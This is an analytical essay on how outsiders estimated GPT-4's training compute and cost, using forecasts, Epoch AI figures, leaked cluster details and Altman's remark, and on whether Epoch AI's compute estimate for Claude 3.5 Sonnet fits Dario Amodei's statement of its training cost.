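The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. A user called Tamay (2022) opened the question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* on 19 January 2022, fourteen months before the model's release. The community prediction is 1.3e25 FLOP, and the site records 2.1e25 as the result. The middle half of the community's probability lies between 4.9e24 and 2.9e25, which includes the leaked total.

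The site doesn't show when the community estimate reached 1.3e25. Forecasters could change their answers until the question resolved on 23 October 2023, three months after the leak, so this may not be a pre-leak estimate. Still, anyone who knew of the leak and believed it would have entered a figure close to 2.15e25, so the lower community value suggests that many forecasts predated the leak or came from people who doubted it. A 2023 forum post gave the Metaculus estimate at the time as 10 to 20 "moles" of FLOP, or 6e24 to 1.2e25, but didn't specify which question.

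The recorded result is probably Epoch AI's estimate. It has the same two digits, and the question's author appears to be Tamay Besiroglu, whom Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2023) lists as a contributor. The leak is a less likely source because its figure of 2.15e25 would more naturally round to 2.2e25. If the result is Epoch AI's estimate, Metaculus scored its forecasters on how well they predicted that estimate.

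A second question, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Barnett, 2022), asked about the same quantity in petaFLOP. The community value is 3.89 billion petaFLOP, or 3.9e24 FLOP, less than a third of the value on the other question. Metaculus resolved this question as "Ambiguous" when it closed on 1 January 2025, although Epoch AI's estimate was widely available by then. This was more cautious than the other question's resolution, because OpenAI has never published the number.

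### When did Epoch AI's estimate appear, and what was it based on?

Epoch AI's figure was public by spring 2023. After GPT-4's release, the February forecaster reviewed the predictions and cited Epoch AI's value as 2.2e25 FLOP. Around the end of spring, another analyst used an Epoch AI estimate of 2e25. The most firmly dated evidence is Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), a question that opened on 30 May, almost six weeks before the SemiAnalysis report. Metaculus set the threshold at 2.1e24 FLOP and described this as about 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute.

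*Inverse Scaling*, a June 2023 study of tasks on which larger models do worse, did not use the figure. It estimated the training compute of every model it evaluated except GPT-4, for which it said "numbers are not available".

Epoch AI now says its estimate of GPT-4's training compute relies on "secondhand reporting" about the hardware and duration. In its database, *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch lists 25,000 A100s and calls the result a rough estimate based on much less information than most other entries. The 90 percent interval runs from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP, a factor of about 5. The entry's "Speculative" grade stands for a much wider factor of 31, probably because the grade reflects the least certain of several values in an entry, and GPT-4's token count is also a guess.

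Epoch AI credits SemiAnalysis for that token count, so it edited the entry after the leak and could have added the chip count then. The current entry therefore doesn't show which hardware reports the spring estimate relied on.

Anyone could have reached Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute from Morgan Stanley's chip count, without knowing anything about the model's size or data. Assuming a 90-day run at an ordinary utilization of 35 percent, 25,000 A100s would perform 2.1e25 FLOP. This doesn't prove that Epoch AI worked that way, but it shows that the estimate didn't require a source inside OpenAI.

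The leaked total is also closer to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 than Epoch AI's own uncertainty would suggest. If its 90 percent interval was well calibrated, the true value had only about a 4 percent chance of falling that close. The match could be a coincidence, or both figures could rest on the same chip count. The people behind the leak may also have used Epoch AI's figure, which was already public, to fill in or adjust a missing number. There is no direct evidence of this, but it would make the two figures agree for reasons unrelated to GPT-4.

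The analyst who had used Epoch AI's 2e25 also checked it without relying on hardware reports, by plotting the test scores of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM against estimated compute, extending the curves, and placing GPT-4 at 2e25 FLOP. GPT-4 did better than the curve on one of four benchmarks, worse on two and as expected on the other, so on average it was on trend. This supports the estimate only weakly, because the analyst couldn't tell from the same method whether another Google model, PaLM 2, was equivalent to 3.9e24 or 1.4e25 FLOP, a more than threefold difference.

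The February forecast also shows that benchmark scores are only a rough guide to compute. Its score prediction assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.2e24 FLOP, about a fifth of the leaked total. Yet the predicted MMLU benchmark score was 79.4 percent, only 7 points below GPT-4's actual 86.4. Scores could have exposed an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 10 or more, but not one that was wrong by a factor of two, such as 1e25 FLOP instead of 2e25.

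There was decent evidence before the leak that training GPT-4 took roughly 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP. The leak adds little precision unless its chip count came from someone with access to the run.

### Why was compute easier to infer than architecture?

Outsiders who got GPT-4's training compute roughly right still got its size badly wrong. In the review of the February predictions, the forecaster estimated GPT-4's prediction error from its MMLU score, combined this with Epoch AI's figure of 2.2e25 FLOP and a range of plausible token counts, and concluded that the model had 300 billion to 500 billion parameters. The leaked total is 1.83 trillion, about four to six times as many, but the leaked number of active parameters is 277 billion, just below the forecaster's range.

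The range depended on a finding from Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind described in 2022. For a fixed amount of compute, a dense model performs best when it has roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. If a model has N parameters and 20N tokens, the counting formula becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N².

For 2.15e25 FLOP, this gives about 420 billion parameters and 8.5 trillion tokens. The commenter's figure of 3e25 FLOP gives 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the same as the model another participant in that discussion proposed.

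The formula counts only active parameters, so someone who assumes a dense model and works backwards from training compute estimates the active parameters, not the total. If OpenAI had built GPT-4 with 64 experts instead of 16 and still used two per token, the model would have had 7.2 trillion parameters but needed almost exactly the same training compute, so even a perfect compute estimate would not have revealed the difference.

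Compute also determines only the product of active parameters and training tokens. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 7.2 trillion tokens would match the leaked compute total as well as one with 277 billion and 13 trillion. Outsiders used the Chinchilla ratio to choose between such pairs, but the leaked figures imply about 47 tokens per active parameter, more than double that ratio, so they tended to overestimate the model's size and underestimate its token count.

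Physical limits constrained estimates of compute much more tightly than estimates of the number of experts, because outsiders roughly knew the hardware, the length of a run and the utilization. They were least sure of the chip count, and even there the February forecaster was off by less than a factor of five. The number of experts was a design choice that OpenAI could keep to itself, and no comparable limit applied to it.

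Outsiders had one good reason to suspect that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. In January 2023, Patel had calculated that training a dense model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million and take about three months on 100,000 A100s. On 25,000 chips it would have taken a year. OpenAI had finished GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and GPT-4 that August, which was too short a gap for such a run. Anyone who believed both Semafor's report of a trillion parameters and the bank's chip count could have concluded that GPT-4 didn't use all its parameters for every token. But this inference depends on the trillion-parameter figure being right, and forecasters who started from compute didn't need to assume it.

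### How GPT-4's estimate passed into other figures

Once Epoch AI's GPT-4 figure was in its database, other estimates began to rely on it. For example, Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, so Epoch AI applied that percentage to its own GPT-4 estimate and got 8.4e24 FLOP. It rejected this result as too low because Inflection had directly reported 1.0e25 FLOP for an earlier model, Inflection-2, and Inflection-2.5 performed better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute and listed it at 1.0e25 FLOP. If that assumption is correct, Inflection's 40 percent implies at least 2.5e25 FLOP for GPT-4.

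Inflection's 40 percent figure can't be treated as new information about GPT-4. Inflection knew its own compute, but there is no sign that it knew OpenAI's, so it may well have calculated the percentage from a public figure for GPT-4. If it did, multiplying the percentage by that same figure would correctly give the compute for Inflection-2.5, even if the figure was wrong for GPT-4. The comparison therefore couldn't be used to check the GPT-4 figure.

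The database entries for xAI's models also refer to GPT-4. xAI said that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4, and that Grok-3 used about 15 times as much as Grok-2. Epoch AI applied the first comparison to its own GPT-4 estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP and listed Grok-2 at 2.96e25 FLOP. It grades the Grok-2 estimate "Confident", two levels above its grade for GPT-4. Epoch AI also had information about Grok-3's cluster and training time, so the Grok estimates would still hold if the GPT-4 figure were wrong. But xAI's comparison with GPT-4 can't be counted as separate evidence for the Grok estimates.

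Epoch AI used GPT-4 as one of three reference points in its search for other models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. It described GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra as "known" to exceed that amount, and looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of the three. Yet its own interval for GPT-4's training compute starts at 8.2e24 FLOP, below the threshold.

People who reuse the estimate often leave out its uncertainty. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) lists GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP next to GPT-3 at 3.1e23, with no range for either, although OpenAI published the details of GPT-3 but not those of GPT-4. By contrast, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the hardware figures as leaked data that SemiAnalysis had analysed.

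An error in GPT-4's estimated compute would matter more for some uses than for others. Epoch AI illustrates the growth of training compute with a rise of nearly eight orders of magnitude between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and GPT-4. If the GPT-4 figure were wrong by a factor of 2, that trend would hardly change. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) would be affected much more, because its count of runs per month depends directly on the GPT-4 estimate. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, 20 runs would become about 10 or about 50.

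Other researchers have used the figure less directly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that GPT-4 took 1e25 FLOP and that this was about 0.01 percent of the world's computing resources, which implies a world total of 1e29 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would have doubled that total. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses Epoch AI's database to work out the environmental effects of training, with GPT-4 as its example, so those results can be no more certain than the database's hardware entry.

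In a later forum discussion, a commenter used figures of about 270 billion active parameters and 2e25 FLOP to calculate that GPT-4 had trained on about 12 trillion tokens. This is close to the leaked 13 trillion because both inputs were close to the leaked figures for active parameters and compute, so it isn't independent evidence for the leaked token count.

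## Why do figures for GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to $500 million?

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is within a few percent of the leaked total, yet published figures for the model's cost differ by more than a factor of ten. Most of the spread comes from what each figure counts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the final run at $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. An independent analyst, in a report posted on a forum in 2023, arrived at $500 million by counting the purchase of the hardware. In between are the $63 million from the July 2023 Twitter thread and Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

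| Cost | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | hardware's loss of value during the final run, plus energy |
| $63 million | July 2023 thread | final run, at about $1 per chip-hour |
| about $80 million | Cottier and colleagues' average ratio, applied to GPT-4 | final run, at cloud rental prices |
| more than $100 million | Altman, April 2023 | unspecified |
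| $140 million to $190 million | calculated from Cottier and colleagues' cost shares | hardware, energy and staff for the whole development |
| about $500 million | forum analyst | purchase of the hardware, plus up to a year of running costs |
| $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | purchase of the hardware alone |

Nearly all of these could be right at the same time.

### How $800 million of hardware becomes a $40 million run

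Cottier and colleagues start from the price of an A100 chip, which was $15,000 in 2020. They multiply it by 1.66 to cover the server and by another 1.23 to cover the network, which gives about $30,600 per chip. At that price, a cluster of 25,000 chips would cost about $770 million. This is close to the $800 million they give for GPT-4's hardware, so they evidently assumed a cluster of roughly the leaked size.

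The next step is depreciation. Newer chips offer more speed for the same money, so Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value per year, or about 28 percent. They count from 90 days after the A100 went on sale in May 2020. If GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days and ended in August 2022, the hardware had been losing value for about 1.73 years when the run began:

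$30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.73) ≈ $17,500 per chip.

The run's share of that value depends on its chip-hours. With 25,000 chips running for 95 days, there are 57 million of them, and the formula gives

$17,500 × (57 million ÷ 8,760 hours per year) × 0.14 × ln 10 ≈ $37 million.

Cottier and colleagues assume that servers draw 75 percent of their rated power on average and that cooling and power distribution add 10 percent in a Microsoft data center. At a rated 0.8 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds only about $3 million. That brings the total to $40 million, the same as their published figure.

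This works out at about 70 cents per chip-hour, while the thread's $63 million implies about $1.10. Both figures assume roughly the same number of chip-hours, based on the leaked chip count, so neither can confirm the other, and both are wrong if that count is wrong.

The choice of depreciation rate has little effect on the estimate. A faster rate means the run uses up a larger share of the hardware's value, but it also means the hardware was worth less when the run began. Even an extreme rate of 0.3 orders of magnitude per year raised the estimates by only 30 percent on average, which would take GPT-4 to about $52 million. The price of the chips and the number of chip-hours are much less certain. For models trained on GPUs, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or from $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. So Altman's figure could be compatible with this estimate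 even if he meant the same kind of cost.

Cottier and colleagues could check their method on only two models. The final training run of BLOOM, an open model, cost about $1.2 million, assuming its share of the project's grant matched its share of the energy. They estimated $0.8 million. The training log for OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million, and they estimated $0.7 million. If their GPT-4 estimate was too low by the same proportions, the cost would be $60 million to $113 million. Two cases can't establish a bias, but both estimates were too low, as one would expect when the developer pays for rented computing and the estimate covers only depreciation and power.

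Their second method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud provider's price. By default they use the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested showed that large customers pay less than the list price. Across all the models, this method's estimates are about twice as high as the first method's, which would put GPT-4 at about $80 million if its ratio is typical.

According to a later report, *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, Microsoft charged OpenAI about $10.30 per hour in 2024 for a server with eight GPUs. The public price was $13.64 on a three-year plan and $27.20 without a commitment. If those rates applied to A100s, the leaked 54 million to 60 million chip-hours would have cost $70 million to $77 million at OpenAI's price, $92 million to $102 million on the public three-year plan, and about $184 million to $204 million without a commitment. OpenAI may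 have paid more in 2022, when the chips were newer.

### What experiments and staff add

Cottier and colleagues multiply the final run's compute by a factor that covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They infer this factor from other models. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, smaller versions of the model took about 63 percent of the compute, which implies a factor of 2.7. GPT-3's smaller versions imply a factor of only 1.14, but that leaves out failures and other experiments. Cottier and colleagues settled on a range of 1.2 to 4 with a median of 2.2, which raises their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million.

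The staff cost estimate is based on the 284 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4. It assumes that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model and cost $330,000 a year, including equity, which comes to about $19 million for each year of development.

Cottier and colleagues analysed four models in this way. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the development cost, staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. GPT-4's total cost is $140 million to $190 million if $90 million is 47 to 64 percent of it. The upper end is probably too high, because Google's Gemini Ultra, which had 941 listed contributors, had the largest staff share. Leaving out equity raises the hardware share to 61 to 76 percent and lowers GPT-4's total to between $118 million and $148 million.

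Counting the whole development instead of only the final run is therefore enough to raise the cost from $40 million to more than $100 million. This result depends on the factor used for experiments, and there is no evidence for that factor from GPT-4 itself. With a factor of 1.2, the hardware would cost only about $45 million, and the total might stay just below $100 million. With a factor of 4, the hardware alone would cost nearly $150 million.

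### The case for half a billion

The forum analyst wanted to know how much a company must spend to create a model that competes with the best. The analyst therefore counted the cost of buying all the hardware, plus staff, power and maintenance while the company designs and trains the model. The estimate relied mainly on what AI companies had reportedly spent and raised, rather than starting from chip-hours.

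OpenAI's spending in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, is the most direct evidence. Citing documents seen by Fortune, Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported OpenAI's projected expenses for that year: computing and data would take $416.45 million, staff would take $89.31 million, and other operations would take the remaining $38.75 million. The companies declined to comment. The analyst excluded other operations and used the first two figures as a guide to the breakdown of GPT-4's cost. They add up to $506 million, of which 18 percent is staff, the same share that the analyst gives for a frontier model. In effect, the half-billion estimate assigns almost all of OpenAI's 2022 budget to GPT-4.

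The budget total is fairly credible. TheWrap's *OpenAI Reportedly Lost $540 Million Developing ChatGPT in 2022* relays a separate report by The Information with nearly the same number, and Futurism attributes that report to people familiar with the losses. But those people may have seen the same documents as Fortune. Kahn also gives $544.5 million as the projected net loss, when it is actually the sum of the three expenses. With projected revenue of just under $30 million, the loss should have been about $515 million.

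Assigning the budget to GPT-4 is harder to defend, because the same money had to pay for ChatGPT's development, the image generator DALL-E 2 and the computing that served OpenAI's customers. At $1 to $1.50 per chip-hour, GPT-4's final run would have cost $54 million to $90 million, or 13 to 22 percent of the computing and data budget, leaving plenty for experiments and other products. A large computing budget is therefore what one would expect if the lower estimates of the final run's cost were right.

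The accounts are more useful as a check on the leaked cluster. Renting 25,000 A100s for all of 2022 would have cost $219 million at $1 per chip-hour and $329 million at $1.50, so OpenAI could have afforded them. If the accounts had shown a computing budget of $50 million, the leaked chip count or training time would have been in serious doubt. Fortune published the figures from the accounts almost six months before the Twitter thread, so they can't have come from it. The accounts are consistent with the leaked cluster, but they would also be consistent with one half the size.

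The analyst also cited Anthropic's reported claim to investors that the next version of Claude would cost $1 billion to train, with about as much compute as GPT-4. The claim came from a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) describes the billion as the cost of developing "Claude-next", a model ten times more powerful than existing ones. The TechCrunch passage in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* specifies that the plan required a billion dollars in spending over the next 18 months. Such spending can include salaries, experiments and hardware that the company will keep using.

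TechCrunch also reported that Anthropic expected to need on the order of 1e25 FLOP. At GPT-4's leaked utilization, that would take about 26 million A100-hours, which would cost less than $40 million at $1.50 each. Anthropic either planned to spend most of the billion on something other than the final run or expected to use far more compute than the deck stated. Anthropic was also using the deck to raise money, which gave it a reason to present the next model as expensive.

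OpenAI's fundraising is even weaker evidence. The analyst argued that OpenAI must have had large expenses because it raised $10 billion in 2023, after raising only $1 billion in 2019. But Kahn reported that Microsoft invested another $2 billion between those deals, so OpenAI had more money before 2023 than the analyst assumed. GPT-4 had also finished training five months before the $10 billion deal, so that money reflects what OpenAI and Microsoft expected to spend later, on all products.

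Finally, the analyst checked the half-billion figure against hardware prices. At $15,000 each, 25,000 A100s cost $375 million. If chips make up 70 percent of a cluster's price, the whole cluster costs about $536 million. Cottier and colleagues' estimate is higher, at $800 million, because they allow more for servers and networking. If GPT-4's cost means the purchase price of the hardware, half a billion may be too low. However, the match with OpenAI's budget is probably a coincidence. OpenAI trained on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built, so its computing expenses were largely payments for using hardware, and there is no reason for one year of those payments to equal the hardware's purchase price.

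### Who should pay for the chips after training?

A reader commenting on the forum report objected that the estimate made the total cost of compute about seven times that of the final run. The reader thought two or three times seemed reasonable, but seven would mean that OpenAI had used 86 percent of its compute on other work before the run. The reader also pointed out that hardware can still be used after training. If OpenAI paid $375 million for the chips and used them for six months of testing, three months of training GPT-4 and nine months of serving customers, testing and training would account for half of the price, or $188 million. The final run's three months would account for $62.5 million, almost exactly the leaked cost, though the reader chose the periods only as an illustration.

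The analyst admitted to being unsure whether to subtract the hardware's remaining value, but gave two reasons for not doing so. Depreciation is hard to calculate in a fast-changing market, and the resale value of AI chips depends on whether AI models make money. If GPT-4 had failed commercially, the chips might have lost much of their value too, so a company that bought them was risking the full price.

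That is a good reason to use the purchase price as a measure of the capital at risk, but a poor reason to call it the cost of GPT-4. The analyst even suggested that OpenAI's A100s might have come to be worth more than it paid for them. If so, the hardware lost no value during training, and Cottier and colleagues' figure of $40 million is too high.

Another commenter, who had managed cloud budgets of several million dollars, argued that the true cost is always well above the chip price times a depreciation rate. A developer may have to repeat part of a run. It can't safely sell its chips if it will need them for another model in a few months, and customers don't fill the whole cluster the day after training ends. Cottier and colleagues' formula includes only the cost of chip-hours used in training, so it leaves out the hours when chips sit idle.

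The figures differ partly because of how rental contracts work. Low hourly prices are available only to customers who commit for years, so the analyst compared a multi-year rental to a mortgage. Renting 25,000 chips for three years at $1 per chip per hour costs $657 million. A company could sign that contract, use about $60 million of it for GPT-4's final run, and truthfully give either number as the price of being able to train the model.

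### Does Altman's remark settle the matter?

According to Kundu's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, someone asked Altman at an MIT event about speculation that training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He replied that it had cost more than that and didn't elaborate. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) dates the event to 13 April 2023.

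The $100 million figure therefore came from the questioner, and Altman said only that the cost was more than that. Five days after the event, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million", omitting the "more than".

Altman was asked about "training", which could mean the final run or everything that led to the finished model. If he meant the whole development, his answer fits Cottier and colleagues' results well. If he meant the final run, the leaked chip-hours would have to cost at least $1.67 to $1.85 each. That is well above the thread's assumed price of about $1, but close to Microsoft's later public three-year price of $1.71. Including the thread's vision training, which adds about 15 percent to the compute, lowers that minimum to between $1.45 and $1.61. So even if he meant only the final run, his answer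 conflicts more with the thread's assumed price than with its account of the run.

Altman certainly had access to the real number, and he spoke three months before the thread appeared, so his remark didn't come from it. But his remark is imprecise. Estimates of $140 million, $500 million and $800 million all fit "more than $100 million", and estimates below $100 million can also fit if they are recalculated with a different price or a wider definition of cost.

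Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million is only weak evidence against the lowest estimates of its compute. At the leaked utilization, the February 2023 forecast of 5.6e24 FLOP implies about 15 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $22 million at $1.50 each. If experiments had quadrupled that, compute would have cost about $88 million, and staff and other costs would have needed to add only $12 million. With Cottier and colleagues' median factor of 2.2, compute would have cost about $48 million, and a total above $100 million would have been much harder to reach. An estimate near 2e25 FLOP is easily consistent with a total above $100 million, so we can't tell from the remark whether the true compute was 2e25 FLOP, 4e25 FLOP or more.

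## Did outside estimates match what Anthropic said about Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI used the model's test scores to estimate its training compute at 3.6e25 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization and ordinary rental prices, a run of that size would cost about $50 million to $100 million, so the two figures are compatible. But the match is weak evidence for the estimate, because Amodei's remark fits almost any amount of compute between 5e24 and 8e25 FLOP. Other passages in his essay suggest a cost below about $50 million. If so, Epoch AI's figure is probably too high, though by no more than its method's usual error.

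### What Amodei disclosed

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* answered claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. The software developer Simon Willison dates the essay to 29 January 2025. DeepSeek had released its V3 model about a month earlier and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the week before. Nvidia's share price had then dropped by about 17 percent. Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China and argued that DeepSeek's low costs didn't weaken the case for doing so.

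He described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a mid-sized model and declined to give an exact cost. Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier, roughly between late January and late April 2024. He added that it "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". Willison wrote that he hadn't seen these details before.

Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first on 20 June 2024 and an improved one that it dates to 22 October 2024. The training dates fit the June model. The choice of version probably matters little for the compute estimate, because the two performed similarly when Epoch AI tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They scored 56 and 58 percent, with a standard error of more than 2 points on each score.

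Amodei's remark is more useful than Altman's about GPT-4 because it gives a rough upper limit as well as a lower one. It is also clearer about which costs are included. In a footnote, Amodei separates the cost of training a specific model, which was $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, from the much higher cost of a company's research and development. He compares Sonnet using the training cost, so he most likely meant the final run.

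Amodei didn't explain whether Anthropic had counted rent or a share of the hardware's purchase price, or whether the figure included training after pretraining. The second omission is probably minor, because he wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

Amodei also had a reason to prefer a low number in the essay, because the less Sonnet had cost, the less remarkable DeepSeek's $6 million looked. He was in a position to know the cost, and this motive is no evidence that he misstated it. But "a few $10M's" is vague enough that he could have leaned towards the low end without writing anything false.

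### How much compute does the remark allow?

At its loosest, "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $90 million. To convert that into compute, suppose that Anthropic used chips like Nvidia's H100, with a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. One such chip would perform 3.56e18 FLOP in an hour at full speed, so

training compute = (cost ÷ rent per chip-hour) × 3.56e18 × utilization.

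| Cost | Rent per chip-hour | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $4 | 30% | 5.3e24 |
| $40 million | $3 | 40% | 1.9e25 |
| $48 million | $2 | 50% | 4.3e25 |
| $90 million | $2 | 50% | 8.0e25 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 15. The vague price accounts for a factor of 4.5, and the unknown rent and utilization account for the rest.

A forum commenter did a similar conversion and got 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP, with a best guess of 4e25. The low end assumed $40 million at $4 per hour and 30 percent utilization. The high end assumed $80 million at $2 per hour and 50 percent utilization, with 8-bit arithmetic. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so the high-end inputs give 1.4e26 FLOP, which the commenter evidently rounded to the nearest power of ten. Nothing public shows which number format Anthropic used.

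The chips Anthropic uses and the prices it pays for them aren't public either, and the company doesn't depend only on Nvidia. According to *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), Amazon was preparing 400,000 of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic by December 2024. Those chips came too late for the original Sonnet, but because Anthropic has such close ties to a chip maker, it may have paid prices that don't appear in any rental market.

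### A tighter limit in the same essay

Amodei's argument about DeepSeek can help narrow the range. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about a factor of 4 per year. He also judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than the leading American models, by an amount equivalent to about a factor of 2 in training cost. By his reckoning, it would have been normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier.

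Amodei then wrote that, even at DeepSeek's stated cost, the company was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". If he was comparing V3 with Sonnet, Sonnet cost at most 8 × $6 million = $48 million, and probably less. He also said DeepSeek's saving was less than a factor of 10, which would put Sonnet below $60 million.

This is an inference, and both of Amodei's factors are rough guesses. Elsewhere in the passage he wrote that a model 3 to 4 times cheaper was due by then, which would make the expected saving 6 to 8 times and the limit $36 million to $48 million. But he presumably knew what Sonnet had cost, and he would hardly have described DeepSeek's saving this way if Sonnet had cost $90 million, 15 times DeepSeek's figure.

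With a limit of $48 million, the largest possible run in the table is 4.3e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6e25 FLOP is still within the possible range, but near the top.

### What would 3.6e25 FLOP have cost?

The conversion also works in reverse. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 3.6e25 FLOP needs about 25 million H100 chip-hours. The table shows the cost in millions of dollars.

| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $2 per hour | At $3 per hour | At $4 per hour |
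|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34 million | 67 | 101 | 135 |
| 40% | 25 million | 51 | 76 | 101 |
| 50% | 20 million | 40 | 61 | 81 |

Six of the nine results are below $90 million, so the estimate easily fits the loosest reading of the remark. Only one is below $48 million, and it requires both the lowest rent and the highest utilization.

Meta stated that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, with 3.8e25 FLOP. If Epoch AI's imputed figure for Sonnet is right, Anthropic's run was almost as large. At the 38 to 41 percent utilization that Epoch AI records for Meta's run, Llama would have taken 26 million to 28 million chip-hours, not counting time lost to failures. That would cost $52 million to $56 million at $2 per hour, or $78 million to $84 million at $3.

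The cost could be higher if the chips lost time during training. Meta reported that training the smaller Llama 3 70B took 6.4 million chip-hours. The counting formula gives 6.3e24 FLOP for that model, which is 28 percent of what the chips could have done in those hours. At that rate, 3.6e25 FLOP would take 37 million chip-hours and cost $73 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Epoch AI assumed 43 percent utilization for the same model and got 9.8e24 FLOP from the chip-hours, then averaged the two results. So the two standard methods can disagree by more than half even when a developer publishes the model's size, token count and hardware time. An estimate converted from "a few" tens of millions of dollars can't be more precise than that.

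Amodei himself used DeepSeek-V3 as a yardstick. According to Data Center Dynamics, DeepSeek calculated that its training run would have cost $5.6 million on rented chips, although it hadn't rented them. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used H800 chips, for which Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15 to 35 percent, so the run would have performed between 1.5e24 and 3.5e24 FLOP. At the same cost per operation, 3.6e25 FLOP would have cost $58 million to $135 million.

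DeepSeek's figure also deserves some caution. Amodei pointed out that outsiders can download V3 and check its size, but they can't check how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on.

In each of these comparisons, 3.6e25 FLOP looks high for a model that cost less than $48 million. The most likely reason is that Anthropic got better scores from its compute than the developers of the models Epoch AI compared Sonnet with. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements, some of which halve the compute needed for a given result. If Sonnet needed half as much compute as the comparison models to reach its scores, the true figure would be 1.8e25 FLOP. That run would have cost $25 million at $2 per hour or $38 million at $3, and both figures comfortably fit the remark about Sonnet's cost.

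### How badly wrong could the estimate have been?

Suppose training Sonnet took 1.9e25 FLOP, the result for $40 million, $3 per hour and 40 percent utilization. The imputed estimate would then have contradicted the loose reading of the remark only if it was more than 4.2 times too high or 3.6 times too low. Because the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, its estimate would usually have been consistent with the remark.

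The $48 million limit makes the test harder, because an estimate more than about 2.2 times too high would fail. The method could easily have missed by that much, so passing is some evidence that it works. But this evidence depends on an inference from Amodei's reasoning about DeepSeek, and the limit is calculated from the most generous rent and utilization in the range.

The remark was much more useful for ruling out larger claims. A cost of $300 million, let alone $1 billion, would be far outside any reading of it. The talk of "billions," if taken to mean the cost of a single model, was therefore wrong for this one.

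### Did Epoch AI make its estimate before or after the remark?

Epoch AI probably published its figure of 3.6e25 FLOP after Amodei's remark, though no page confirms the date. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) still named Claude 3 as an example of a model whose training compute was unknown. Epoch AI's table comparing open and closed models, made after Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, left the compute blank for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure appears in the mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP, where Epoch AI quotes Amodei's remark next to it.

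The order matters less here than it did for GPT-4, because imputation doesn't need a price. Epoch AI also ran the same procedure on other closed models and got, for example, 1.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.8e25 for GPT-4o, so it would have been hard to adjust Sonnet's result without treating it differently from the rest. The researchers could still have discarded a figure that contradicted the remark, but few figures would have contradicted it.

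Elsewhere in the same list, Epoch AI says Claude 3.5 Sonnet likely used "around 1-4e25 FLOP", similar to GPT-4. Applying the method's average error to the imputed value of 3.6e25 would give a range of 1.6e25 to 7.9e25. Epoch AI's range extends much further below the imputed value than above it, so the researchers must have considered something besides the imputation. They may well have used Amodei's remark, and if they did, the range can't be tested against it.

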